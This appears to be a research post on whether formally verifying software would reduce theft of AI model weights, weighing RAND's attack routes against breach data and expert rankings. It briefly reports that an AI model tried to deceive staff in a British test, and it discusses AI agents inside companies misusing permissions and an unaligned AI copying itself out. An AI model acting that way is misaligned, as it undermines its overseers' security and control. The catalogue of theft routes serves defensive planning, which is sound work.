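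The value of e depends on which properties are proved. Two of the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were failures to check who was making a request. One let strangers upload files to SAP's business software without permission, and the other let them run code on Oracle's. A proof that every upload requires a valid login would have ruled out the SAP flaw, but a no-crash theorem like those for the 123 libraries would not have. An e of 0.8 is plausible only if the specifications cover permissions as well as memory safety. If they cover only memory safety and e is 0.3, the remaining loss is 0.93.

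### RAND's 38 routes after verification

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack routes, which make it possible to examine the same problem without breach counts. The table sorts these routes by how software proofs would affect each one, under the generous assumption that the company has verified all the software between an attacker and the weights against sensible specifications. A route is closed if the attack needs the software to break its specification, narrowed if only some versions of the attack do, and untouched if the attack works on software that behaves exactly as specified.

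| RAND's category | Closed | Narrowed | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws with a patch; reported flaws without a full patch; single zero-days; zero-days at scale | None | None |
| Existing credentials | None | Password guessing; expanding illegitimate access | Social engineering; exposed credentials |
| Undermining access control | Code flaws in the access-control system | Encryption and login weaknesses; deliberate backdoors | Secrets that a protocol depends on |
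| Bypassing the main defences | None | Wrong settings; weaker alternative logins | Less secure copies of the data |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine-learning software | Tampering with the machine-learning supply chain; prompts that make a system run code | Extracting weights through queries; distillation |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | None | Disconnected networks; side channels; eavesdropping | None |
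| Physical access | None | Planted portable devices | Direct access; devices elsewhere; evading entry controls; breaking hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | None | Services and equipment; code in the company's codebase | Vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence | None | None | Bribes; extortion; planted job candidates; pressure on the organisation; access the organisation approves |
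| **Total** | **6** | **14** | **18** |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Eavesdropping counts as narrowed because verified encryption protects data on a tapped cable, though not speech picked up by a microphone in a meeting room. Wrong settings count as narrowed because a proof can cover a network's actual settings if someone has written down what they should be. Stricter readers might move five or six routes from narrowed to untouched. Even the routes counted as closed carry some risk, because the verified systems described earlier still had bugs in their specifications and in the code around them.

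RAND sorts attackers into five categories by resources. Its experts scored how likely each category is to succeed with each route, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). The next table counts the routes with a score of at least 4 (a 60% chance or better).

| RAND's category | People, time and budget | Routes scoring 4 or 5 | Closed | Narrowed | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
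| Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 13 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Leading states, standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 18 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Leading states, top priorities | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | 29 | 6 | 10 | 13 |

An opportunist has two good routes, social engineering and exploiting flaws that already have a patch. Proofs would close only the second. They would also close six of the 29 routes open to a state's top-priority operation, but that might matter little. If a well-defended company cut the success rate of each route to 5%, and a state tried all 29 independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^29, or 77%. Closing six routes would lower it to 69%.

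RAND's scores are rougher than they look. They date from 2024 and are for attacks on an average technology company with basic defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Each score is for the most capable attacker in the category, so the third row combines an insider's access with a syndicate's hacking skills. The experts agreed fairly well about hacking but much less about spies, break-ins and the abilities of states, which matter most for the bottom two rows.

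Methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies RAND's framework to the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper, and lists 44 ways an attacker could get them. A thief can memorize a technique or learn it by talking to an engineer. The experts consulted for the paper considered the ways that rely on people highly feasible even for amateurs, whereas in the 2024 scores amateurs had almost no chance of bribing anyone for weights. A stolen technique is useful only to someone who has the computers and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every later model. A state that can't get the weights might therefore settle for the methods, and h could be above or below 1 depending on what the state can do with them.

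### Opportunists, organised groups, states and AI agents

The formula gives very different results for different attackers. The inputs below are guesses informed by evidence on displacement in crime and after earlier digital defences, and h is 1 throughout.

| Attacker | s | e | d | Remaining loss | Loss that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminals | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
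| Organised groups | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Leading states | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| AI agents inside the company | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Opportunists depend heavily on known flaws and can usually find an easier victim, so s is high and d is low. If that victim is another AI company, the industry gains less than the table suggests. The values at the start of this section apply to organised groups. These groups can hire callers or bribe support staff, but both cost money and expose them to the police.

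For states, e is lower because they have the resources to search for places where a proof's assumptions fail, such as a chip that behaves differently from its model. The value of d is the most uncertain number in the table. If it is 0.5, the remaining loss is 0.93, and if every blocked attack eventually succeeds, proofs don't reduce the loss at all. If a state attacks by several routes at once, s should include only thefts that would have failed without the software flaw.

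AI agents are in some ways easier to contain than people. Gekker and colleagues point out that an agent can run thousands of probes at once but can't plug in a USB device or follow somebody through a secure door without human help. Closing the software routes therefore leaves an agent fewer alternatives than a person has. But d isn't zero, because an agent can still misuse its permissions or deceive staff, as Claude Mythos 5 tried to do in the British test.

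Each row gives the remaining loss as a fraction of the original loss from that attacker, so an overall figure has to weight the rows by each attacker's share of the original loss. Suppose states account for 70% of a company's expected loss from stolen weights, organised groups for 20% and opportunists for 10%. The remaining loss is then 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.64, or 0.91. For users' data the shares might be 10%, 40% and 50%, which gives 0.75. The same proofs would then remove nearly three times as large a share of the expected loss for users' data as for weights.

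### How AI changes the inputs

The breach figures describe 2025. Verizon notes that its data predate the latest AI models, and Kutscher does not think that year's breaches resulted directly from AI. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to slow patching than to AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse.

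Patching was already going badly. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43 as the number of urgent flaws grew. Companies patched more than before but still fell behind, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026).

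Faster patching would solve only part of the problem. Kutscher gives an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning attackers on average began using a flaw a week before its patch came out. If a company then takes 43 days to install the patch, attackers have about seven weeks to use the flaw. The two figures come from different samples, so this total is only rough. A proof removes the flaw before anyone can exploit it, which is its main advantage over patching.

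AI also gives people more flaws to fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of the flaws that Claude finds in open-source software, and acknowledges that maintainers are receiving more reports. When deciding whom to contact, it considers how serious the flaws are and how many reports a project's maintainers already have. The ledger's totals call for caution, because Anthropic lowered three of them in November after finding many duplicates among its reports. A fixed flaw still endangers users who haven't installed the new version.

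Attackers can use similar tools to find flaws, which raises s. Easier proofs raise e, and easier deception raises d. Suppose a company expects to lose 100, including 30 through software. If AI doubles the software losses to 60 and raises the others from 70 to 84, the total rises to 144.

| | Loss without proofs | Saved by proofs | Loss with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, d = 0.25 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
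| After AI, d = 0.25 | 144 | 36 | 108 |
| After AI, d = 0.5 | 144 | 24 | 120 |

Proofs prevent more loss after AI than before it, even if displacement doubles. But the company still loses more than the original 100, so a rise in losses after verification would not mean the proofs had failed.

### Where experts would spend next

Gekker and colleagues published their ranking of AI security priorities in July 2026. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored the importance of 68 projects at a workshop. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing work on it. The paper combines the three:

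*cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))*

| Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Ways to assess companies' security | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Formal verification | 35.2 | 0.03 |
| Government background checks for sensitive staff | 24.2 | 0.48 |
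| Specifications for expert red teams | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| A public collection of security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

Formal verification ranked ninth for importance but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Background checks look about 16 times as cost-effective. The experts evidently considered verification, confidential computing and permission frameworks important but very hard.

A small change in scores can change the order of the importance list. Experts gave scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Ten experts would produce verification's average of 35.2 if three gave it a 5, five a 4 and two a 3. If one more had given it a 5 instead of a 4, the average would have been 44.2 and verification would have ranked fourth.

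The cost-effectiveness figure is probably out of date. The ranking came out three months before Anthropic and Theorem published their proofs about 123 libraries. If AI cut the effort score to a tenth, verification would score about 0.3, above a deterrence strategy but still below background checks. More companies have also started work on proofs since then, and the formula reduces the value of a new project when others exist. That reduction is reasonable for a second collection of guidance but makes less sense for proofs, because one team's verified library can make the next team's work easier.

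The workshop's experts rated provable ways to prevent specific actions by an unaligned AI, such as copying itself out of the company. This is a narrower idea than verifying the company's infrastructure, so they might have scored a verified hypervisor or storage system differently.

The paper discloses that several contributors have a commercial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, the security company that built Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests. It sells security assessments and red-teaming, which both did very well on cost-effectiveness. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, whose products for overseeing AI agents fit the recommendations on permissions and formal verification. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias in the method. The organisers also found many participants through their professional networks. The ranking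 is useful as a record of what a small group of well-informed people thought in early 2026, but small differences in it mean little.

### Verify first or strengthen other routes first?

The best argument for verifying software first is that software attacks are easy to repeat. One flaw in a common library can expose every company that uses it to any attacker with an internet connection, and AI is making such flaws easier to find. One proof about the library can likewise protect all those companies, whereas each has to train its own help desk. Other defences also depend on software. Two-person approval, for example, offers little protection if an attacker can exploit the program that checks the approvals.

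The main reason to start elsewhere is speed. Within weeks, a company can buy hardware security keys and reduce the number of people who can read the weights, while nobody has yet verified a full system for training or serving models. Most of the loss also comes through other routes. At s = 0.3 and d = 0.25, cutting the loss through those routes by 26% would save as much as the proofs do. At d = 0.9, a cut of 3.4% would be enough.

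Stronger defences elsewhere also make proofs more valuable, because a blocked attacker has fewer good alternatives. Suppose d is 0.9 and a company can halve both the loss through other routes and the chance that a displaced attack succeeds.

| What the company does | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Verifies its software | 0.98 |
| Strengthens the other routes | 0.65 |
| Does both | 0.52 |

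Proofs reduce the risk by 0.024 on their own but by 0.132 once the other routes are better defended, more than five times as much. At d = 0.25 the order hardly matters, since proofs reduce the risk by 0.18 alone and by 0.21 after the other improvements. The third row is probably too optimistic, because attackers who can no longer deceive or bribe staff may turn to software flaws instead, which would make the proofs even more valuable.

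A company worried mainly about attacks by states should therefore start with account resets, staff access and limits on outgoing data, then verify the programs that enforce them. A company worried mainly about ordinary criminals could reasonably start with the widely used libraries in its software, for which others may already have written proofs.
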